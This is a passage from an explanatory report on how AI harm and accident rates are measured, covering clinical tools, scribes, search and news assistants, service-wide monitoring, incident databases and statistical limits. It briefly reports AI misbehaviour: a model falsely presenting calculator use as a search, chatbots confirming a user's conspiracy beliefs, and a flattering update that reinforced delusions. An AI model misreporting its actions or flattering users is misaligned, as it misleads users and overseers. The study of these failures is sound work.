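Penda also uses its logs to calculate a "left in red" rate without physician review. This is the share of visits in which the tool's final check of at least one part of the record was red. Penda can calculate the rate for officers without the tool too, because the software checked their records in the background and hid the results. Korom and colleagues report that the rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups. After Penda made the software faster and coached staff to act on the alerts, the rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

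This log-based rate covers every visit and takes little effort to collect, but it depends on the AI's own judgement. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits whose treatment plan the AI had left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. The colours therefore track the quality of care, but a clinic that counted only red visits as errors would miss many mistakes and wrongly count about a third of the red visits.

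The left-in-red rate also became a target, because Penda showed officers their own rates and how they ranked among colleagues. The AI's only input was the written record, so an officer could sometimes clear an alert by writing a fuller note without changing the patient's treatment. The physicians in the study also worked from the written record, so they might not have noticed that only the note had improved.

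### Law, news and search

Companies that sell legal research tools have advertised them as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. The tools search a collection of legal documents and have a language model write an answer from what they find. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot. The figures describe products from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how the same companies' tools perform now.

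For the largest test on news, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact. *News integrity in AI assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, which it defines as something that could materially mislead the user.

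Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. The overall figure depends on which assistants the broadcasters included. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four gave the same number of answers. The judges worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, though that doesn't make their judgements wrong.

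Google also puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested them for the *New York Times*. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3 gave the correct answer. Only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. An overview did not count as fully supported if any claim in it lacked support, even one unrelated to the question.

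The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test models. Google objected that they don't resemble ordinary searches and that some of the reference answers are wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a total of 4,326 searches, but Webb's team analysed an overview only if it could find the exact passages that the overview cited. AI models judged the overviews, and Oumi's staff checked a small sample by hand.

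Webb also compared the overviews for 158 questions before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but answers that were correct and included an unsupported claim, which makes them harder to check, rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder reports the last two figures as shares of the correct answers. Webb's breakdown shows that they are shares of all answers; as shares of the correct ones, they would be 42% and 60%.

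### Why nobody can rank these results

| Study | System and date | Unit | Sample | Who judged | Result | Follow-up of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 writing notes, published 2025 | Sentence | 12,999 in notes; 49,590 in transcripts | Doctors | 1.47% hallucinated; 3.45% omitted | No |
| Taylor and colleagues | Commercial scribe, 2024 | Note | 356 | The physician who saw the patient | 11.5% with a hallucination; 18% with an omission | No |
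| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes, 2026 | Note | 565 | AI models; clinicians checked a sample | 31.3% with a failure | No |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | Scribe using video and sound | Item of information | 2,160 | Comparison with a human record | 2% wrong | No |
| Agweyu and colleagues, review of records | AI Consult, 2024 | Patient record | 1,469 | Physicians | 7.8% with harmful advice | No |
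| Korom and colleagues | Clinical officers with AI Consult (GPT-4o), 2025 | Visit | 5,666, with and without the tool | Physicians | About 29% with a diagnostic error; 49% with a treatment error | Yes |
| Agweyu and colleagues, trial | AI Consult (GPT-4o), 2025 | Red alert | 1,000 | Expert panel | 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate | Yes |
| Magesh and Surani | Legal research tools, 2024 | Legal question | Preregistered test | Researchers | 17% to 33% hallucinated | No |
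| EBU | Four assistants answering news questions, 2025 | Answer | Over 3,000 | Journalists | 45% with a significant issue | No |
| Webb | Google's AI Overviews (Gemini 3), 2026 | Search | 1,609 | AI models; staff checked a sample | 9% incorrect | No |

The table doesn't show that AI is better at writing medical notes than at answering questions about the news, partly because the units differ. If GPT-4's hallucinations had occurred at random, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put at least one in about 35% of notes. That is three times the 11.5% share that physicians at UC Davis found, even though 1.47% looks far smaller. The real share was probably below 35% because the hallucinations clustered, with 54 of the 191 coming from the experiment that began with a list of facts. Similarly, about a third of the individual claims in the search results lacked support, but 57% of the correct overviews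 contained at least one such claim.

The studies also use different standards for what counts as an error. In the news study, an accurate answer could count as a failure because it didn't name its source. The 9% for search includes only wrong answers to the question, and it would be 61% if every unsupported claim counted. For the scribes, changing the reviewer's instructions moved the result from 28% to 97%, a larger difference than that between most of the rows.

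The tasks also vary in difficulty, even within a single study. Fox and colleagues found failures in 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations and in 13.5% of notes from a small set of scripted ones. Asgari and colleagues drew their transcripts from the same collection of recorded consultations. The search test used deliberately hard questions, as many benchmarks do.

Testing products side by side removes some of these problems. Fox and colleagues gave all three scribes the same consultations and found failures in 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes. They still declined to rank the products. The scribe with the lowest rate had received written transcripts, while the other two received audio. When the reviewer counted any error worth correcting, the order of the other two reversed.

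The rates are more useful for tracking changes when everything else stays the same. Asgari and colleagues improved the prompt for one type of note over several experiments, and major omissions fell from 61 to none in 25 notes. A hospital could use the published studies to decide which mistakes to look for in its own scribe's notes, starting with those involving allergies and medicines, and then measure its own rate before and after each change.

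### How few of the studies counted harm

Eight of the ten studies in the table counted errors but didn't measure whether they led to harm. Some couldn't, because their patients were actors or characters in a script. Others rated how much harm an error could do. At UC Davis, 5.3% of the scribe's drafts had an error that might have been serious if the physician had signed the draft unchanged. According to the scribe's vendor, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left about 15% of drafts unedited. The unedited drafts may have been correct, or the physicians may not have read them closely. Taylor and colleagues didn't measure how many serious errors remained in the signed notes.

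In the Kenyan review of 1,469 records, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) got past the clinical officer and appeared in the final documentation. The advice also fully removed a risk from the officer's original notes in 118 cases. But the review didn't establish how many patients took a wrong drug or became ill as a result.

An error can also spread after the doctor signs the note. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) point out that other people copy and summarise signed notes, and other AI tools read them. Sorin and Klang argue that researchers should measure safety at that later stage, because a small mistake in one note can grow as it passes through the patient's record. A wrongly recorded aspirin allergy, for example, might do nothing for years and then affect treatment in an emergency.

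Studies of legal, news and search tools didn't measure losses either, and nor do OpenAI's figures for its own research agents.

Korom and colleagues tried to find out what happened to patients. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and about 38% answered. Of those whose clinical officer had the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda's staff also file a report when they learn that a patient may have been harmed. None of those reports showed that the AI's advice had actively caused harm, although staff can report only the cases they hear about.

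The later trial comes closest to an accident rate. It followed patients for 14 days, and experts judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers didn't (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and 1 extra failure per 1,000 patients. Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths to the AI.

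Errors were much more common than harm in these clinics. Physicians in the first study found treatment errors in about half of visits, while about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. The definitions and the patients differed, but most of the errors evidently did no harm that anyone could detect within two weeks. It is also unclear how much patients benefit from fewer errors. If treatment failures fell by the same 13% as treatment errors, there would be about 3 fewer per 1,000 patients, a difference the trial was too small to confirm or rule out.

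The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. They considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and practical difficulty. They also say that when a general-purpose tool is used across all of primary care, a measure tied to one disease captures too little of what the tool does, and serious harms of every kind are too rare to measure in a trial of affordable size.

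## Rates for whole services and for the industry

Companies that run popular chatbots can search more conversations in a week than the Kenyan trial could have collected in years. Some have published rates for a whole service, and other researchers have tried to estimate rates for all chatbots or for advanced AI in general. Such a rate might show how common a harm is (its level), or only whether the harm is becoming more or less common for the same amount of use (its trend).

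### What companies measure on their own services

The estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI published similar figures for two other kinds of distress:

| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
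| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, and the first figure for messages also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so estimating the harm it does also requires knowing how often it responds badly. OpenAI reported only that replies about self-harm that fell short of its standards became about 65% less common in live traffic after it updated the model. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, even with OpenAI's figures for how many people were in distress. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

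*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, came closer to counting harm. It used AI classifiers to look for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Disempowerment here means that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. In one pattern, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them.

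| What the classifiers found | Conversations per million |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 760 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 480 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 180 |

The 480 are not a subset of the 760, because the classifiers looked for actual effects in moderate cases as well as severe ones. The researchers think the last two figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Sampling error is small, with a range of about 450 to 520 for the 480. Classifier errors could matter more. Over 95% of the classifiers' ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier could pass this test while often confusing "moderate" with "severe". The study therefore supports a rough estimate of the rate for one service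 in one week.

That level depends heavily on what people were using Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Like any overall rate, it would change if the mix of uses changed.

The evidence for a trend is weaker. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations that users rated, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on complaints to find this harm would miss much of it.

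OpenAI has since measured unwanted behaviour by its models directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about the use of tools. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and calculated rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply from the model.

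OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) mainly aimed to predict the rates of unwanted replies before a model's release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the unwanted ones. After the release, they compared their predictions with live traffic. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later found 35.2.

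Calculator hacking is dishonest but rarely hurts anyone, and it was the most common misaligned behaviour measured in an earlier model, GPT-5.1. A total for all 20 categories would therefore be a poor measure of harm. Separate rates for each category are more useful, and 11 of the 20 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

These rates are real levels, but only for part of the service. Williams and colleagues studied only the "Thinking" models and left out business accounts, coding agents, other companies' products built on the models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. OpenAI also says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Behaviour slightly rarer than that could still occur about 12,000 times a day on a service that handles 2.5 billion messages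 a day.

Similar monitoring is possible for agents. *Wink* (2026) describes classifiers that check 10% of a coding agent's daily traffic, about 8,000 runs, for misbehaviour. The developers required at least 80% of each classifier's flags to be correct. This threshold limits false alarms but doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the classifiers miss.

People outside these companies can rarely check any of this because they generally have no access to users' conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. They can run the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI could measure that error only because it could compare the estimates with its own live traffic.

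### Self-harm conversations with all chatbots

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate a rate for all chatbots in the United States. Using their SORT form, they asked in how many conversations a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
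| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by 45%.

To estimate exposure, they took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18% were American, and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly American chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of them had a relevant conversation each week.

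For the share of undesired responses, they used OpenAI's test results: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The 2024 rate is therefore 0.60 however many people used chatbots. In 2025, the number of users affects the rate only through its timing. If use grew steadily during the year, about 44% of the conversations fell in the first period, 20% in the second and 36% in the third:

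0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 33%

If the test results had stayed at 60%, the rate would have been 0.60 in both years. The rate fell only because one company's test results changed, and the calculation applies those results to every chatbot.

For those tests, OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce a bad response, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The rates also vary from test to test. The August version of GPT-5 failed 23% of the time on the test in that post, but 12.6% and 19.5% of the time on two other self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). So neither 0.60 nor 0.33 is believable as an absolute level. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, there would have been 240,000 bad ones in 2024 instead of 2.4 million.

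The trend is more credible, because if the tests exaggerate failures by the same factor each time, the exaggeration cancels out. One step in the trend, the drop from 20% to 8%, is also a 60% reduction, close to the 65% reduction OpenAI observed in live traffic.

The earlier drop, from 60% to 20%, has no such support. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, the main model of the previous year, but a fall from 60% to 8% would mean 87% fewer. If GPT-4o's rate was 60% and the clinicians were right about the 52%, the rate for 2025 would be between 0.43 and 0.49, depending on how the August model performed.

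Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much as OpenAI's. The assumption that all chatbots behave alike became more important over the two years, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to 60%. If the other chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and their rate stayed at 0.60 all year, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.42, a drop of 30% instead of 45%.

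Mengesha and colleagues call their confidence "medium". They also ran a simulation in which each estimate could be wrong by a stated factor. Exposure grew while the rate fell in 59% of simulated cases, and both rose in 10%. In the remaining 32%, the trend was too small to classify. The simulation treats errors in the two estimates as unrelated, but both estimates depend on the same count of users, so a mistake in that count would mostly cancel out of the rate.

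Their method works better when the data on harms and exposure come from separate sources. For driverless cars, they took crashes from federal records (537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025) and estimated mileage from industry figures. The rate fell from about 9 to about 5 crashes per million miles, and in their simulation, the chance that the rate really fell while exposure grew was 91%. They declined to give a trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Recorded breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50, but that probably reflects a change in which organisations contributed data, and no source recorded which breaches involved AI.

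### Yearly counts of incidents

For most kinds of AI harm, the only figure published regularly is the number of incidents recorded in a public database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites annual totals from Stanford University's AI Index: 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of about 55% a year.

Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that some of the increase reflects more attention from journalists (Booth 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The total also combines opposite trends. In 2025, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell, while reports of harmful interactions with chatbots rose. Reports of deliberate misuse had grown eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, more than a third of incidents have involved an unknown AI developer, so nobody could use the database to compare companies'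 incident counts.

The total also depends on the database. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's collection held 9,218. The OECD's count is higher partly because its software groups articles within a four-day window, so it may count an event again when newspapers return to it months later.

These counts give a minimum number of harms and can alert people to new kinds of harm. They can't show whether AI is becoming safer to use, because use is growing too. ChatGPT alone went from about 300 million weekly users to 850 million during 2025.

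### Dividing incidents by use

Trout and colleagues tried to correct for this growth. They wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile but lacked the data to calculate one, so they compared how fast incidents and use were growing. They built an index for each, set both to 1 in 2023, and divided one by the other.

| Index | Data | What the data measure |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI Incident Database, generative AI only | Harms reported in public |
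| | Lawsuits over generative AI | Harms that somebody alleges |
| | OpenAI's moderation actions, notices from users and child-safety reports | Misuse, including attempts the company stopped |
| | Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports | The same |
| Use | ChatGPT's weekly users and Gemini's monthly users | Number of people |
| | ChatGPT's daily messages, and tokens (pieces of text) processed by all providers | Amount of use |
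| | Business spending on AI models, counted twice | Money |

By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77, or growth of 94% a year, which they round to 100%. The usage index had reached 19.26, or 339% a year, which they round to 350%. The ratio is therefore

3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196

which is a fall of about 80% in two years.

The ratio falls by between 69% and 89%, whichever one series is left out. Of the 45 versions that leave out one or two series, 44 show a clear decline. In the other version, which measures incidents using only the companies' own reports, the ratio rises sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute this rise partly to missing data for 2023.

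Leaving out series can't reveal a bias that affects most of them. Journalists may stop covering ordinary failures as AI becomes routine, and the researchers suspect this underreporting is growing. If the share of incidents that become public halved between 2023 and 2025, the true fall would be about 60%. If that share dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level, there would be no true fall.

Some of the growth in use also brought few new opportunities for harm. Reasoning models can use many times more tokens to answer the same question, and Google's token count includes the AI built into its search engine. Business spending grew 25-fold while incidents in the database roughly doubled, but most of those incidents involved consumers.

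The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the combined index, which fell by an average of 56% a year. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the two fell by about 12%. But moderation figures are a poor measure of harm, because a company that gets better at finding misuse will report more of it, and the figures can jump when a policy changes. The comparison excludes OpenAI's removal of publicly discoverable chat links in 2024, which would have made up over 80% of the actions it took on its own initiative that year.

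Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They describe the incident index as "a very noisy signal" and note that it doesn't distinguish harms from near misses. They have only three yearly data points and little information about failures inside businesses, which have reason not to disclose them. They conclude that use is growing substantially faster than incidents. The evidence supports that conclusion for incidents that become public, and it makes a fall in harm per use plausible. It doesn't establish the actual rate, because both indices start at an arbitrary value of 1, or the size of the losses.

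### Phases instead of rates

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes assigning each type of AI incident to a phase instead of relying on a precise rate. Health officials do the same with outbreaks during an epidemic, when they have to act before they have reliable case numbers. The paper defines six phases: no evidence that the incident occurs, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. The suggested response depends on the phase and ranges from early monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits.

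Most of the definitions still depend on a rate. In the "rapid expansion" phase, for example, incidents grow faster than use of the technology. The paper tests the idea on self-driving cars, which have good exposure data, and on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), which don't.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report both their collisions and the miles they drive. The researchers assigned a phase to each month twice, first using incidents from the AI Incident Database and then using the official collision reports. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The monthly counts were also barely correlated, at 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The news reports in the database were therefore almost useless for working out the phase, and news coverage is the main source of data for most other AI harms.

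Mileage data at least allowed the researchers to separate risk from growth in driving. The number of incidents in the database was flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, though possibly by chance. Yet the paper puts self-driving cars in the "rapid expansion" phase as of February 2025. The mileage data ended three months earlier, and the classification used raw incident counts where mileage was missing. The paper attributes the expansion to growth in the number of cars, but such growth doesn't meet its definition of the phase.

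Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used stars on GitHub as a substitute. GitHub is a website where programmers share code and star projects to bookmark them or show approval. The researchers added up the stars for eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every two years to allow for tools falling out of use.

Unlike a mile driven, which is a chance for a car to crash, a GitHub star isn't an attempt at fraud. One person might star a tool and never run it, while another might make a thousand videos with it and never star it. Stars also leave out commercial services that criminals can use without visiting GitHub. The result held when the weight given to each star declined faster, but that can't show whether stars follow the number of deepfakes.

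After adjusting for stars and public interest in deepfakes, the paper found that deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for 43 months. It acknowledges that this describes reporting relative to the availability of tools and doesn't measure risk. The result is reasonable evidence that reported incidents increased more than stars and public interest would predict, but it doesn't show the risk per deepfake or reliably show how that risk changed.

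Choosing the phase also required judgement. The paper's six-phase rules put deepfakes in the "endemic and mitigated" phase, but the researchers labelled them "endemic and unmitigated" because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. They want expert panels to make such decisions, using the statistics as one source of evidence. A panel on self-driving cars could check its decision against mileage and collision records, but a panel on deepfakes would have no equivalent records.

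## How much use a rate needs and how long it stays valid

Even complete records of harm and exposure can't establish a low accident rate if the system has been used too little. Rarer harms take more use to measure, and the system has to stay much the same while that use builds up.

### The rule of three

Suppose an assistant completes *n* tasks and none of them ends in harm. Its accident rate may still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If every task has the same chance *p* of harm, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

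(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After *n* tasks without an accident, an analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

To show that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a company therefore needs 300,000 clean tasks. How long that takes depends on how busy the assistant is:

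| Rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | At 500 tasks a day | At 100,000 a day | At 1 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 14 hours | 4 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 days | 7 hours | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600 days | 3 days | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 164 years | 300 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 16,400 years | 82 years | 3 days |

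An annex to the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic. It requires 300,000 failure-free demands for the strictest level of software that acts on demand, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022).

An assistant whose true rate is below the limit can still easily fail this requirement. If its rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without a harm. Even at 1 in a million, the chance is 74%. After one harm, the company needs about 474,000 tasks in total to support the same claim, or 949 days at 500 a day. If the company changes the assistant to prevent a repeat, the count starts again for the new version.

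The company also has to notice every harm. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) includes perfect detection of failures among the conditions for this kind of calculation. If a company learns of only half the harms, it needs 600,000 tasks with no known harm instead of 300,000.

### What 26 seconds of use leaves out

A service that handles a billion tasks a day could reach 300,000 in 26 seconds, but a rate based on those tasks would be of very little use. They would come from countries where people were awake at the time, and 26 seconds is too short for a long conversation or for a child given a wrong dose of medicine to become ill.

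Daniels and Tudor make a similar point about software in general. Running a million copies of a program for an hour gives a million hours of use, but no evidence about what happens in the second hour. They think engineers should not use these statistics for most software. Their example is a program that counts its runs and fails when the counter overflows on run 65,536. After 65,535 clean runs, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 1 in 22,000, but the next run is certain to fail.

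Estimating a failure rate from past runs assumes that every run has the same chance of failure. Ladkin argues that software can come close to meeting this assumption if it returns to the same starting state after each use, as some reactor protection systems do. An agent that keeps notes from one job to the next starts each job in a different state, so a thousand first jobs without a failure are weak evidence about its hundredth job.

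### Very low rates can't be shown by testing

Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that nobody could show, before complex software entered service, that it met the strictest safety requirements. For some airliner equipment, the chance of failure had to be below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take 82 years to accumulate those hours.

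Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice, backup systems with different designs, and the fall in failures as testers correct faults. They found that combining this evidence supports a stronger claim, but one that could still fall short of the requirement by several factors of ten. Engineers could then put the system into service with limited confidence, keep it out of service, or accept a less strict requirement, at least at first. Littlewood and Strigini wanted people to treat the last option openly as a decision about acceptable risk.

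*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) still takes this view, although faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more use. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. These doubts apply strongly to AI. A company could replay 300,000 old questions overnight, but it would need something to mark the answers, and the result could depend heavily on the marker's instructions, as it did for the medical scribes.

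Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure rate testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Other writers often credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but the two deny having set one. For an AI deployment, the limit depends largely on how much use the system gets before it changes.

### How long a model stays in service

AI companies retire models on a published schedule. The table uses dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from OpenAI, and counts each model's period of use from the date in its technical name. The last column gives the lowest upper limit on the harm rate that a deployment could show by running 500 tasks a day for that whole period without any harm.

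| Model | Days until retirement | Lowest limit at 500 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 365 | 1 in 61,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 427 | 1 in 71,000 |
| GPT-5 | 491 | 1 in 82,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 640 | 1 in 107,000 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 891 | 1 in 149,000 |

Only the last two models stay available for the 600 days needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. With GPT-4.1, the deployment would reach that point 40 days before the model became unavailable. Newer models won't necessarily last longer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and commits to keeping it available only until November 2027. Google's *model versions* lists at least 486 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

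Customers also get limited time to test a replacement. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A shop that started running the new model on all its requests when the notice arrived would complete 30,000 tasks by the deadline, enough to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its general models, enough to show a rate below about 1 in 30,000.

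### Changes under the same name

A model can change long before it is retired. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience but that the company doesn't disclose. Even a disclosed change is easy to miss if the model's name stays the same. Over 19 months, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases. DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, but a business whose software requested "deepseek-chat" would have received a new model about every two months.

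The best evidence on how often undisclosed changes happen comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one company) and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers looked for large, sudden shifts.

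Researchers found 37 suspected changes in the equivalent of 42.8 years of monitoring one endpoint, or 0.86 a year. If changes arrived at that steady rate, an endpoint would have about a 24% chance of going 600 days without one. But the rate varied widely between companies, and 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Two hosting companies declined to give the researchers details about suspected changes, although one said it makes changes regularly.

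Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, this is compatible with up to 3 ÷ 6.9 = 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or one every 2.3 years.

Some changes in a model clearly affect harm, though a detected change may not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same technical name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

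People who use ordinary chatbots have even less information. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that offer both a chatbot and direct access for developers, and found that none disclosed which dated version its chatbot was using.

### What can change besides the model

The accident rate of a deployment can change while the model stays the same. On three occasions in 2025, the chatbot Grok served users of the social network X with altered standing instructions. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

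The same GPT-5 model can also give different results through Microsoft's Azure service than through OpenAI's own, because Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's service doesn't. Many assistants also search a collection of documents before answering. If a pharmacy uploads a new dosing leaflet with a misprint, its assistant may start giving wrong doses that day. A new tool, such as one for issuing refunds, can make an agent more dangerous.

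Users change as well. Parents who have had good answers for months may stop checking the packet, or start asking about stronger medicines. Zhao argues that a change in the service, in how people use it, or in how somebody judges the results can be a reason to reassess a claim.

Some of these dependencies are hard to list in advance. Ladkin describes software whose developers had deliberately avoided GPS. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

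### One fault in many places

The rule of three and most simple formulas for uncertainty assume that each task's result is independent of the others. Deployments that share a model violate this assumption, because one bad update can reach all of them in the same week. Trout and colleagues give the example of a 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI withdrew it a week later, after many people found that it reinforced users' delusions.

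Suppose a service records 100 harms in 10 million tasks, a rate of 10 per million. If the harms are independent, the usual 95% range for a count of 100 is about 81 to 122, which gives a range of 8.1 to 12.2 per million for the rate.

Now suppose that the 100 harms came from 5 faults, each of which hurt 20 people before the maker corrected it. The analyst really has a sample of 5 faults, and the 95% range for a count of 5 is 1.6 to 11.7. Multiplying by 20 gives between 32 and 233 harms:

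| Assumption | 95% range, harms per million tasks |
|---|---|
| 100 independent harms | 8.1 to 12.2 |
| 5 faults with 20 harms each | 3.2 to 23.3 |

The second range is about five times as wide, even though the tasks and harms are the same. It would be even wider if some faults hurt far more people than others.

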